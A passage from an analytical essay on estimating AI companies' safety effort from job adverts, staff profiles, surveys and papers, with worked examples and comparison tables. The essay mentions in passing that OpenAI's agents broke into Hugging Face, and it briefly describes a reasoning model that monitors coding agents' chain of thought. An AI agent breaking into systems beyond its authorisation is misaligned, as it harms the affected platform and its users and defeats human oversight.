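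The snapshot selects organisations instead of individual jobs, which avoids the hardest sorting problem. It includes all 24 openings at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. A month earlier, the anonymous website had classified six of roughly 18 Goodfire openings as sales and only one as safety. Counting every job as safety is already generous for a company like Goodfire, and it would make no sense for Anthropic, which the snapshot leaves out of its total because most of the company's roles aren't safety work. To measure Anthropic's safety share, someone would have to classify its jobs one by one, and the complete feed would help only to establish the total number of openings.

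### Why openings don't show the size of a team

The number of staff in post is a stock, and the number who join or leave over a year is a flow. Openings depend on the flow of new hires and on how long the company takes to find them:

openings at any time = hires needed per year × years to fill a post

This is an instance of Little's law, a standard result about queues. It applies when hiring is fairly steady and each advert is for one job. The table uses invented teams of 100 people each.

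| Team | Hires per year | Leavers per year | Time to fill a post | Openings at any time | Change in staff over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 30 | 5 | 3 months | 7.5 | +25 |
| Stable | 5 | 5 | 3 months | 1.25 | 0 |
| High turnover | 30 | 30 | 3 months | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slow to hire | 5 | 5 | 18 months | 7.5 | 0 |

The growing team and the stable team are the same size at the start of the year, but one has six times as many openings as the other. Three of the teams have the same number of openings, although only one of them is growing. Judged by openings alone, a company whose safety researchers keep resigning would seem to be putting as much effort into safety as one expanding its team by a quarter. To distinguish them, an outsider would need to know how many people left, which job adverts don't include.

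Differences in how long posts take to fill also distort the safety share of openings. Suppose a company makes 100 hires a year, ten of them in safety. If safety posts take six months to fill and the others take two, the company has five safety openings and 15 others at any time. Safety makes up 10% of its hires but 25% of its openings. Posts that require rare expertise, say in both machine learning and nuclear physics, probably take longer to fill than sales jobs, so this error could be common.

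A daily record lets an analyst count how many adverts appear and disappear over a month instead of how many are open on one day. But companies rarely explain why they removed an advert. FirstIn reports 55 OpenAI roles as "filled or pulled", a category that would include both a successful hire and a cancelled role.

### What a single advert can stand for

Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single advert for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. The longest-running OpenAI advert in FirstIn's record, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years. FirstIn suggests that such adverts mean the hiring standard is too high, the pay is wrong, or nobody is accepting offers. But a company could also keep one advert open and hire from it repeatedly, so a tally would not distinguish a team that had recruited a dozen people this way from one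 that had recruited nobody.

Companies fill many jobs without advertising them publicly. They recruit through referrals, approach senior people privately, buy whole start-ups for their staff, and move their own employees between teams. If a company moved 20 engineers from product work to safety, its safety effort would rise without any change to its careers page. Anthropic has made internal transfers of this kind. The AIS Hiring Snapshot suggests that senior posts are especially likely to go unadvertised.

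Searching job titles for "safety" can both undercount and overcount safety jobs. Anthropic has advertised for an "Enforcement Analyst" on radiological and nuclear harms, according to Axios' *Help wanted*, published in July 2026. That is safety work under almost any definition, but the search would miss it. It would find OpenAI's advert for a data scientist in safety, which lists fraud, biosecurity and alignment research among the useful backgrounds. The title alone doesn't show whether the person would protect customers from scams or study how to control future models. A job titled only "Research Engineer" is even harder to classify, and generic titles cause the same problem in staff profiles.

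Reading the full description reduces these errors, though an advert may describe the team's aims in more detail than the job's daily tasks. Companies also write adverts to attract applicants, many of whom want to feel that their work makes AI safer.

For these reasons, adverts are better evidence that a company wants to start a kind of work than of how much of that work it does. Denain and Hutcheson found them most informative about new ventures, such as OpenAI's consumer device. An advert for a nuclear specialist shows that a company wants that expertise, even if outsiders don't know how many such specialists it already has.

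### Vacancies that make the news

Vivid job titles help to attract journalists, who pick out a few safety vacancies and ignore the rest. Axios counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to stop the misuse of its models, covering explosives, nuclear weapons, scams and cybercrime. Pay was in the middle to upper $200,000s. A company spokesperson said the titles name the exact harm to help attract the right candidates.

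If Anthropic still had about 430 openings in July, those 32 would be 7% of them, between the 4% and 15% from the May tally. The company also told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety. The openings can't confirm that, because the number of people hired depends on how long each post takes to fill. With 32 such posts always open, Anthropic would hire 128 people a year if each took three months to fill, but only 32 if each took a year.

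News coverage can be even more selective. In May 2026, one OpenAI vacancy among nearly 700 made the news because it offered up to $445,000 for studying the risks of AI systems that improve themselves. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* described the pay as a sign of how seriously OpenAI took the hire. Anyone who judged the company's hiring from headlines would notice unusual safety jobs with high salaries, but not whether it had stopped advertising ordinary ones.

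Some openings with "safety" in the title are for people who will publicise safety research. OpenAI, for example, has advertised for a *Research Communications Manager, Safety* to plan how it presents its safety research to journalists, policymakers and the public. The advertisement lists the job in the communications department, but a title search would count it as a safety role.

Marketing Brew found more jobs of this kind in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. One was for a "strategic narrative and impact lead" on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, whose tasks included reviewing the effects of the company's safety work. OpenAI has since taken the advert down. Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had also advertised for people to shape their public messages on subjects that included safety or security.

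Most of these jobs shouldn't count as safety effort. The one at Intelligence and Investigations is harder to classify, because it would support threat reports, which can help other companies defend themselves. A few communications jobs could change a small total considerably. If a title search found 18 safety openings, three of them in communications, removing those three would lower the count by 17%.

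Communications staff can also affect the other proxies. If they help researchers turn internal work into papers and blog posts, the company publishes more safety research.

### Following up an announced post

OpenAI's search for a head of preparedness is a rare case in which outsiders can follow a vacancy after the initial news coverage. The company advertised the post in December 2025, and chief executive Sam Altman warned that it would be stressful (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). The hire would lead the framework that OpenAI uses to track dangerous capabilities in its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

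About five weeks later, Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro had taken the job, so the vacancy was real. Scandinaro had been on a safety team at Anthropic, according to *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026). But the post already existed, since OpenAI had moved an earlier head of preparedness to other work in 2024. The hire also added nobody to the two companies' combined safety staff. If Anthropic then advertised for a replacement, a tally would show an extra safety opening there because Anthropic had lost a member of its safety staff.

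An outsider could check over the following year whether a new head has a team. Staff profiles or a team page might list people who report to the head, new adverts might mention the team, and system cards might credit it with particular tests. The most direct evidence would be a statement from the company of how many people and how much computing power the team has.

Job advertisements provide a little evidence about Scandinaro's team, Preparedness. The $445,000 vacancy in May shows that OpenAI was willing to pay for at least one more researcher there three months after it hired him. It doesn't show how many people already worked on the team or how much computing power they had, and the Superalignment team reportedly lacked computing power even though it had the staff.

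## Headcounts built from professional profiles and team pages

Professional profiles and team pages show who already works at a company, unlike job adverts, which makes them the closest of the four proxies to safety effort. Outsiders have used them to make two estimates that cover several frontier companies. One estimate for Anthropic is three times the other.

### 373 people at four companies

The larger estimate appeared in Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026). After the companies declined to give her staff figures, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate. According to the full text in Mint, Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373, about 3.4% of an estimated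 total workforce of more than 11,000.

Anthropic accounted for 119 of the 373 and the other three companies for the remaining 254, which the column doesn't break down by company. A month earlier, Olson had put Anthropic's workforce at roughly 2,000, in a column quoted in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic's safety share was about 6% and the other three companies' combined share about 2.8%. Anthropic's share would still be higher unless its safety staff were more than twice as easy to detect as the other companies'. They may well be somewhat easier to detect, since people who joined a company known for safety have a reason to mention the subject in their profiles.

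Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, to include keeping AI systems aligned with human values, keeping them secure, and making sure they don't send users into psychosis. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, it also counted people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

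Including bug-bounty participants makes the share slightly too high, because they are not employees and so add to the safety count but not to the 11,000. The column also describes all 373 people as working full time on safety, which is unlikely to be true of many people who report flaws for a reward.

The generic titles are a more useful addition, because many safety researchers have them. But these titles don't show what someone works on, so Glass.ai must have needed other evidence, such as a news article or a mention of safety in the profile. The search probably missed engineers with a generic title and an otherwise empty profile. Olson acknowledges that the analysis likely misses some relevant staff. The column doesn't report precision or recall, so readers can't tell whether the search missed more people than it wrongly included.

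Olson concluded that the companies' investment in safety looked negligible compared with their spending on more powerful systems. The count supports the weaker claim that few people at these companies have a visible connection to safety work. Headcount is also a poor measure of results. In one of her own examples, a core team of about a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the DeepMind work on protein folding that won a Nobel Prize.

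### Safety work outside the safety teams

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low but again declined to provide better ones. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team contributing from across the company. xAI did not reply.

Anthropic gave the most specific answer. It said that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", and that 119 "materially understates" the number of its people whose day job is reducing the risks of advanced AI. In July it told Axios that it had hundreds of people dedicated to safety, which is consistent with that answer.

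This reply contains two claims that need different evidence. If Glass.ai overlooked people who work on safety full time, Anthropic could show it with a count of staff by function and the definition it used, without naming anyone. Safety work that other teams do alongside their main jobs is harder to demonstrate, because the company would have to estimate how much of their time it takes.

The time that other staff spend on safety could change the total a little or a lot. Suppose a company has 119 full-time safety staff and 1,000 engineers on other teams. If the engineers spend 5% of their time on safety, they add 50 full-time equivalents. If they spend 20%, they add 200, and the total is 2.7 times the number of people with safety jobs. A staff survey or a sample of project records could narrow the range. The company would also have to decide what counts as safety work, since an engineer who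 stops a coding tool from deleting a customer's files improves the product and makes it safer. An independent check would make the result more believable, and repeating the estimate every year would show a trend.

Outsiders can find some evidence of embedded safety work. A system card may credit people from product teams with particular tests, and a posting for an ordinary engineering job may list safety duties. These details don't show how many hours the work takes.

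Nobody can test the claim until a company publishes a figure. A company could give the same reply to a count of 50, 119 or 300, so the reply doesn't help readers judge how far off Glass.ai was. Olson took the lack of official numbers as a sign that safety might not be the priority the companies say it is. That inference is fairly weak, because these companies keep many other figures private too. It still has some force, because competitors would learn little from a single total, and a company with an impressive one would have good reason to publish it. But publishing it would also give critics a baseline for the following year.

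Embedded work may also be growing. OpenAI has been moving some responsibility for safety out of separate teams and closer to the people who develop its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. The article gives a good argument for each arrangement. Safety researchers who sit with developers can spot a problem before most decisions about a model are made, while a separate team is better placed to resist colleagues who want a quick release.

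The change makes headcounts harder to interpret, whichever arrangement is safer. If 30 people move from a safety team to a model-development team and keep doing the same work, a count based on team names falls by 30, just as it would if the company had told them to stop working on safety.

### A survey that asks for the number

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, surveys companies directly for its safety index. It asks for the name and purpose of each team that focuses mainly on technical safety research, and the team's approximate number of technical staff in full-time equivalents. Companies must count each person once, under their main team. These rules avoid several problems with profile counts, and a company could answer in a few lines.

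Few have done so. The table combines answers from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), its December 2025 report and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No number | No number | No number |
| Anthropic | No response | No number | No number |
| Google DeepMind | No response | No number | No number |
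| xAI | 4 | No number | No response |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Declined to say | 20–30 | More than 10 |

OpenAI and Anthropic listed their safety teams in both recent survey rounds but left out the sizes. Meta did the same in July 2026. xAI once reported three people on a team called AI Safety Engineer and one on Product Safety. In 2026 it was one of four companies that didn't respond, along with Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

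Z.ai's figures for safety staff fell by half in seven months, but they don't show whether fewer people were working to make its models safer, because the company changed what it counted. Its December answer covered three teams, responsible for evaluation, safety and post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant). Its July answer covered only a "Safety Center", which works on filters and preventing misuse. The figure "more than 10" is also only a minimum.

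Even if every company answered the survey, it would not settle the argument about safety work embedded in other teams. It counts each person under one main team, so it misses the work of a product team engineer who spends a day a week on safety. Adding a question about safety work in other teams would let companies report how much of it they claim to do.

### Forty researchers or 119 safety staff

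The smaller estimate comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which tried to measure the whole field of AI safety. He estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical safety worldwide and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100.

McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites. For each one, he looked at its team page, LinkedIn and published research, and chose a headcount that seemed right. His technical list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. The non-technical list adds 10 each for OpenAI and DeepMind. It has no entry for Anthropic, although a reader said he should include either all the frontier companies or none. xAI is on neither list.

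These round numbers are informed guesses, and readers who worked at some of the organisations thought several were badly wrong. One reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 technical staff working on safety, but the table lists 10. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, but the table lists 25 people there. Both are university groups, and the figures for much larger and more secretive companies could easily be just as wrong.

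The most important objection came from a reader at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, who said that McAleese had estimated how many people work at AI safety organisations. This leaves out researchers who do safety work elsewhere and don't describe it that way, as well as most people who split their time. McAleese agreed that he was using this number as a proxy for how many people work on AI safety. Readers also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing.

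His growth curve also can't show whether a particular company's team grew. For simplicity, it gives every organisation its 2025 headcount for each year since its founding, so DeepMind appears to have had 30 safety researchers in 2010. Comparing his estimates from different years doesn't solve the problem, because he has also revised them after publication. In later edits to *Estimating the current and future number of AI safety researchers* (2022), he raised his figures for both DeepMind and OpenAI from five to 10, so both teams appear to double between versions without anyone being hired.

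For Anthropic, Glass.ai's figure is three times McAleese's. Across all the companies each estimate covers, Glass.ai's total is 373 and McAleese's is 90, or 110 with non-technical staff. Different definitions could produce a gap this large even if both counts were perfect. McAleese looked for people who spend all their time advancing technical safety research, while Glass.ai included anyone who helps make the systems safe or secure. The table applies both definitions to an imaginary company.

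| Group | People | Research only | Anyone making AI safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Engineers who build filters and monitoring | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Security staff | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Investigators of misuse | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Fellows on temporary contracts | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Bug-bounty participants | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 120 | 40 | 120 |

Different definitions may not explain the whole gap between the real estimates. Glass.ai's figure came out about six months later, when Anthropic was growing fast, and McAleese may have guessed too low. But the table shows why combining the two estimates is misleading. Dividing Glass.ai's 373 by McAleese's worldwide total of 1,100 would suggest that four companies employ a third of the world's AI safety workers, whereas McAleese's own figures for the companies give 10%.

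As with papers, which definition to use depends partly on the wording of the company's promise. The 40 researchers are the relevant count for a pledge about controlling future systems, but the count for a claim about safe products should also include the people who run the filters and investigate misuse.

### Errors in profiles and in the total workforce

Even with an agreed definition of safety staff, a count of profiles misses those who have no public profile. Staff who investigate criminals or government hackers are among the most likely to avoid having one, because it could make them a target. If safety staff are therefore harder to find than salespeople, the count understates their share of all staff as well as their number.

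People are also slow to update their profiles. If 30 people a year leave a safety team of 100 and take four months on average to update their profiles, about 10 people who have left will still appear to be on the team at any time. If 30 new members a year join and take two months to add the job, about five will be missing. The count would be 105, which is close enough for most purposes. The delay matters much more when many people leave at once. If 40 people resigned in one month, most of them would still be listed the month after, when journalists would be most interested in the number.

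Lists of leaders go out of date just as easily. OpenAI named Johannes Heidecke as head of its Safety Systems team in its answer to the Future of Life Institute survey, published in July 2026. That same month, he announced that he was leaving, according to Tom's Guide.

Generic titles create more uncertainty than either of these delays. In a company of 1,000 people, 60 profiles might clearly describe safety work while another 300 say only "member of technical staff". If none of the 300 works on safety, the safety share is 6%. If a tenth of them do, it is 9%, and if a third do, it is 16%. An analyst can look up their papers and talks, but this mostly finds researchers, since people who maintain a monitoring system seldom publish or give talks. Searching for the word "safety" instead would miss most of the 300 and, as with adverts, include some communications staff. Publishing the lowest and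 highest plausible figures would be more honest than reporting a single percentage based on one rule for which titles count.

Contractors and visitors are difficult to assign to a company. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. That is two person-years of work on OpenAI's models, with access to some of OpenAI's internal resources. The team members' profiles will presumably still list Apollo as their employer, so a search for OpenAI staff would miss them.

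Safety effort is what the company itself puts in, so a headcount for OpenAI should include the six visitors only if OpenAI pays for their time. The staff time and computing power that OpenAI provides for the assessment would count either way. McAleese's technical list already includes 19 people at Apollo, so adding the six visitors to OpenAI's total would count them twice in an estimate of the whole field.

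Part-time and temporary work causes a similar error in the opposite direction. A fellow on a four-month contract has one profile but counts as only a third of a full-time equivalent over the year. If a company hires 30 such fellows a year in three consecutive groups of 10, a snapshot shows 10 at a time, which is the right number of full-time equivalents. A crawl that picks up former fellows who never updated their profiles could find all 30.

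A company's total workforce can be as uncertain as its safety headcount. Anthropic's IPO prospectus gives one way to check the figure of 2,000 employees. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the latest 12 months. Revenue over those 12 months must be at least $33 billion, and dividing that by $6.6 million implies at least 5,000 employees.

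Anthropic probably grew a great deal between February and the filing of its *Form S-1* (2026) on October 26, and the figure of 2,000 employees may already have been too low. The 119 safety staff are 6% of 2,000 employees and 2.4% of 5,000. The 2.4% figure certainly mixes dates, because it divides a safety count from March by a workforce from the autumn. The 6% figure could have the same problem if the 2,000 was out of date. At 2.4%, Anthropic's share would be slightly below that of the other three companies instead of twice as high.

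### Estimating the people missing from both lists

An analyst with two separate lists of safety staff can use the overlap between them to estimate how many people are on neither. McAleese found such an overlap in 2022, when four or five leading authors from a research forum appeared in his figures twice. Double counting inflates the total when lists are added together, but the amount of overlap also indicates how complete each list is.

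Biologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch more and see what fraction are marked. If half are, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

For safety staff, the two catches could be the company's authors of safety papers and the people whose profiles describe safety work. Suppose an analyst finds 60 authors and 80 profiles, with 40 people on both lists. The lists contain 100 different people. Since 40 of the 60 authors also turned up in the profile search, that search seems to find two-thirds of safety staff. If 80 people are two-thirds of the team, the whole team has 120, so 20 people are on neither list. As a formula,

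estimated total = people on list A × people on list B ÷ people on both

The method requires both lists to use the same definition of safety staff and describe the same date, and the analyst has to recognise a person who appears under slightly different names. If the analyst fails to match five pairs such as "J. Smith" on a paper and "Jenny Smith" on LinkedIn, the overlap falls to 35 and the estimate rises to 137. Including people who don't belong on a list also raises the estimate. If 16 of the 80 profiles belonged to former staff who were not among the authors, the correct calculation would use 64 profiles and give 96.

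The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. This is probably false for safety staff. Researchers publish papers and have reasons to keep an informative profile, while the people who run monitoring and security often don't publish or maintain detailed profiles. The next table shows the effect in a company with 100 researchers and 100 monitoring and security staff.

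| | Researchers | Monitoring and security staff | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Authors of papers | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Found through profiles | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| On both lists | 48 | 3 | 51 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 151 |

The formula works for each group separately but gives an estimate of only 151 of the 200 people when the analyst combines the groups. Researchers dominate both lists, so the lists overlap heavily and each looks more complete than it is. Most of the people missing from the estimate work on monitoring and security, which publication counts also miss.

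The obvious remedy is to estimate each group separately, but that requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and it leaves very small numbers. Only three people from monitoring and security are on both lists. If by chance there had been two, the estimate for that group would be 150, and if there had been four, it would be 75.

Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If the most prolific researchers put their work on personal websites and neglect LinkedIn, fewer people will be on both lists than if the lists were independent. In the earlier example, an overlap of 30 instead of 40 would raise the estimate from 120 to 160. For frontier companies, an underestimate seems more likely, so an estimate from clean lists is best treated as a minimum. A third list, such as the people credited in system cards, would help show how strongly the first two depend on each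 other.

Glass.ai's list would be a poor choice for this method even if the firm published it. The firm searched news articles and company websites as well as profiles, so it probably found people more easily if they had written a well-known paper. Its list would therefore overlap heavily with a list of paper authors, which would make both look more complete than they are.

### When AI agents do the work

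Headcounts are a consistent measure of effort only if each person does roughly the same amount of work from one year to the next. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are making that less true. Mint, citing the prospectus, reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

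If even a small part of the increase in these figures is real progress, 100 engineers in 2026 get more done than the same number did in 2024. The figures don't mean that each engineer achieves 45 times as much, because more code is not necessarily better code and Anthropic chose the numbers for a document meant to attract investors.

Safety teams use agents too. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI lists "Automating Alignment" among its safety projects and describes using a reasoning model to monitor its staff's coding agents. The model reads each agent's full conversation history, including its chain of thought, and alerts staff to actions that may break security rules or go against what the user wanted. A few people could run a system that reads far more than they could themselves. Most of the effort would then be computing power, which profiles don't show.

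A company's safety share of staff can therefore stay the same while its safety share of total effort changes greatly. Suppose a company has 100 safety staff and 900 others, and its agents do as much work as another 5,000 people. If only 2% of the agents' work is on safety, the result is as follows:

| | Safety | Everything else | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Agents, as equivalent staff | 100 | 4,900 | 2% |
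| Total | 200 | 5,800 | 3.3% |

If the agents spent 20% of their time on safety work instead, its total share would be 18%. Outsiders counting profiles would see 10% in both cases. A shortage of chips like the Superalignment team's matters more as agents do more research.

Small changes in spending on computing can outweigh large changes in staff. Anthropic has long-term commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030, according to Mint. That is roughly $100 billion a year. Moving 1% of that to safety would provide about $1 billion a year, more than the cost of paying $1 million each to all 373 people Glass.ai found at four companies.

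Agents can inflate paper counts as well. A team of 10 researchers that writes 10 papers a year, with five authors each, might write 40 if agents run the experiments and draft the text. A simple count would show four times as much safety research from the same staff time. Weighting papers by the number of authors would not help, because the total would rise from 50 author credits to 200. Counting each author only once a year would still give 10, the right number of people, but would leave out the computing power the agents used.

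AI agents may speed up some kinds of research more than others. A study that tests an existing model for bad behaviour needs mostly code and computing time, so it is probably easier to automate than research that requires training a new model from scratch. If so, safety's share of published papers could rise even if companies divided their staff and computing power as before.

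## Checking the proxies against each other and against inside information

The published figures on papers, staff and job openings don't all put the same company first. If they did, outsiders could be fairly confident of the ranking, because each proxy has different faults. A few figures have also come from inside the companies, and they match some of the outside estimates much better than others.

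### Google DeepMind leads on papers and Anthropic on staff

The table puts the main published figures side by side. A dash means that nobody has published a usable one.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference safety papers with any author from the company, 2019–2026 | 51 | 107 | 74 | – |
| Safety articles under ETO's broad definition, 2019–2024 | 76 at most | 363 (all of Google) | 76 at most | 124 |
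| Trend in safety's share of published items, to 2025 (Finke) | Down | Slightly up | Up | – |
| Full-time technical safety researchers, 2025 (McAleese) | 40 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Safety staff, broadly defined, March 2026 (Glass.ai) | 119 | – | – | – |
| "Safety & Alignment" openings, May 2026 | 18 (4% of all) | 6 (9%) | – | – |
| "Trust & Safety" openings, May 2026 | 48 (11%) | – | 58 (9%) | – |

Of the three companies, Anthropic has the fewest conference papers and the most researchers. That works out to 1.3 papers per researcher at Anthropic, 3.6 at Google DeepMind and 4.9 at OpenAI. These ratios don't measure productivity. The papers go back to 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, and OpenAI's total includes work by people who have since left. Anthropic posts much of its research on its own websites, which a conference dataset leaves out. Google DeepMind's total is high partly because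 it includes 65 papers that other organisations led.

Meta's position changes even more. It has more safety articles than OpenAI or Anthropic in ETO's count but only five researchers in McAleese's. Both figures could be right, because many researchers at a large company do work that fits ETO's broad definition without being the full-time safety specialists McAleese was looking for.

The trends in the third row don't contradict the staff figures, because a company can have the largest safety team while safety's share of its output falls. The decline in Anthropic's share is also doubtful, since Finke's program missed the company's alignment blog.

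Anthropic leads in McAleese's headcount and in the number of alignment openings, and its safety share in Glass.ai's count may also be the highest. These results support each other less than they seem to, because McAleese and Glass.ai both relied on LinkedIn and company websites. If Anthropic's staff describe their safety work online more readily than staff at other companies, both estimates are too favourable to Anthropic.

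Two sources sometimes rest on the same count. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the company as hiring 32 safety and security specialists. Axios had counted 32 such openings that month, so the entry probably repeats Axios's number. The entry's title also presents job openings as completed hires.

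### Figures from inside the companies

Former employees, current researchers and the companies have given a few staff figures. Each figure is based on its own definition, and each source has some interest in how the number looks.

| Figure | Who counts | Source and its interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: about 30, then about 16 (August 2024) | Staff working on the safety of future, highly capable systems, in Daniel Kokotajlo's judgement | A former employee who criticises the company |
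| Google DeepMind: 30 to 50 (August 2024) | The alignment and frontier safety teams, with flexible boundaries | A team member, who would want the team to attract recruits |
| xAI: 4 (July 2025) | Technical staff whose main team does safety research | The company, answering a survey used to grade it |
| Z.ai: more than 10 (July 2026) | Technical staff of its Safety Center | The company, answering the same survey |
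| Anthropic: "hundreds" (July 2026) | People dedicated to safety, with no definition | The company, answering a journalist |
| Anthropic: about 150 moved (spring 2026) | Product engineers sent to security, reliability and privacy work | The company, writing after security incidents |

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he quit in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his account that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that could do most economically valuable work as well as people can. Some of the departures came after his own, so he must have learned of them from others. But Goldman names ten people who left besides Kokotajlo, and outsiders could confirm their departures from public profiles. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, and its quoted statement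 didn't dispute the numbers.

Kokotajlo's figure of 16 is the number of people left from an original group, so it may not be the size of OpenAI's AGI-safety staff in August 2024. If OpenAI had hired ten AGI-safety researchers while others were leaving, it would have had 26. His figure is good evidence that many experienced people left, but weaker evidence of how many people were doing the work afterwards. It also leaves out staff who make current models safer, whom Glass.ai's definition would include.

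In the same month, researchers at Google DeepMind wrote that their safety teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked how big the teams were, one of the researchers said that any number from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted. That range excludes people working on present-day safety or on robustness to attack. Given those growth rates, the teams had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

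These figures allow a rough check of McAleese's estimates. His revised 2022 figure of 10 for DeepMind looks too low, though the company's merger with Google Brain may account for some of the later growth. His 2025 figure of 30 is at the bottom of a range that was already a year old, and the teams had been growing fast. For OpenAI, his estimate of 15 technical researchers is close to Kokotajlo's 16, but the agreement is weaker evidence because McAleese could have read Kokotajlo's number first.

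The inside figures also support ranking Google DeepMind above OpenAI. In August 2024, even the low estimate of Google DeepMind's AGI-safety staff was nearly twice the number left in OpenAI's group, under fairly similar definitions. OpenAI would have needed about 14 new recruits to match it. Finke's curves in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, by contrast, show safety's share of published items rising at both companies, although Google DeepMind had been expanding its AGI-safety staff and OpenAI had lost almost half of an experienced group. The curves draw on only about six OpenAI posts a year, so they could hardly have shown the loss.

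No comparable figure exists for Google DeepMind in 2026. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe two years of work by the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team but don't give the team's size. They also explain why papers and team pages now reveal less than they did. In 2024 the team did much of the work on the company's framework for severe risks, but by 2026 this work was "spread across a huge number of teams across Google". The team also now spends more of its time getting safeguards into Google's products.

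Shah and Farquhar also write that most of the team's effort on overseeing stronger AI systems goes into debate experiments that haven't been published yet, and that most of its work on developing safeguards is unpublished. The effort could therefore have grown a lot even if an outsider found the same number of papers and names in 2026 as in 2024. The post is part of the team's public case for its work and appeared alongside a recruitment notice, so numbers would make its account of growth more convincing.

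### Three events that the proxies should have registered

A good proxy should change when safety effort changes. Outsiders now know when two teams closed at OpenAI and when one large transfer took place at Anthropic. The table gives the change each proxy could have shown. The delays are estimates based on how long it takes to finish research, fill posts and update profiles.

| Event | Papers | Job adverts | Profiles and team pages |
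|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ends Superalignment, May 2024 | Down after six months to two years, possibly up at first | Up or down within weeks | Down within a few months |
| OpenAI ends Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Probably no visible change | Probably no visible change | Slightly down within a few months |
| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers, from April 2026 | A post or two, almost five months later | No visible change | No visible change |

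OpenAI's paper count would have been slow to reflect the end of Superalignment because research already under way could still come out. A team that is breaking up might even hurry to release what it has. Later papers by people who moved to another frontier company would count for that company, so one departure could lower OpenAI's total and raise a competitor's. The count could also have fallen for reasons other than departures, since Kokotajlo told Goldman of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. If he was right, OpenAI's published work on that subject would have fallen by more than the number of staff working on it.

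OpenAI would have advertised more safety jobs if it had tried to replace the people who left, and fewer if it had given up the work. The only available trend, from the 80,000 Hours job board, shows a fall, but the board had also become stricter about which OpenAI roles it would list.

Staff profiles were the best of the three proxies for this event, provided that someone searched them before and after. Kokotajlo said some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so the searcher would have had to look people up by name instead of by team.

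Headcounts taken years apart can miss such a change completely. McAleese estimates that OpenAI had 10 technical safety researchers in 2022 (a revised figure) and 15 in 2025. Taken at face value, these estimates show 50% growth and give no indication that a group of about 30 formed and then lost 14 members in between.

The end of Mission Alignment is harder to interpret. A keyword search for "alignment" would count the team as safety research, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have classified it that way. In December 2025, while the team still existed, OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute a list of seven subteams and projects in technical safety research, and Mission Alignment wasn't on it. The list may not have been complete, but it suggests that the closure is weak evidence of how much technical safety research OpenAI does.

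None of the published estimates could have shown that closure. Glass.ai counted only once, published the result the following month, and gave no separate figure for OpenAI. Epoch's tally of job adverts from early March has no safety category. For both OpenAI teams, news reports revealed the change much sooner than any proxy did, but such reports depend on a company announcing the change or somebody leaking it.

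### Whether Anthropic's transfer was safety effort

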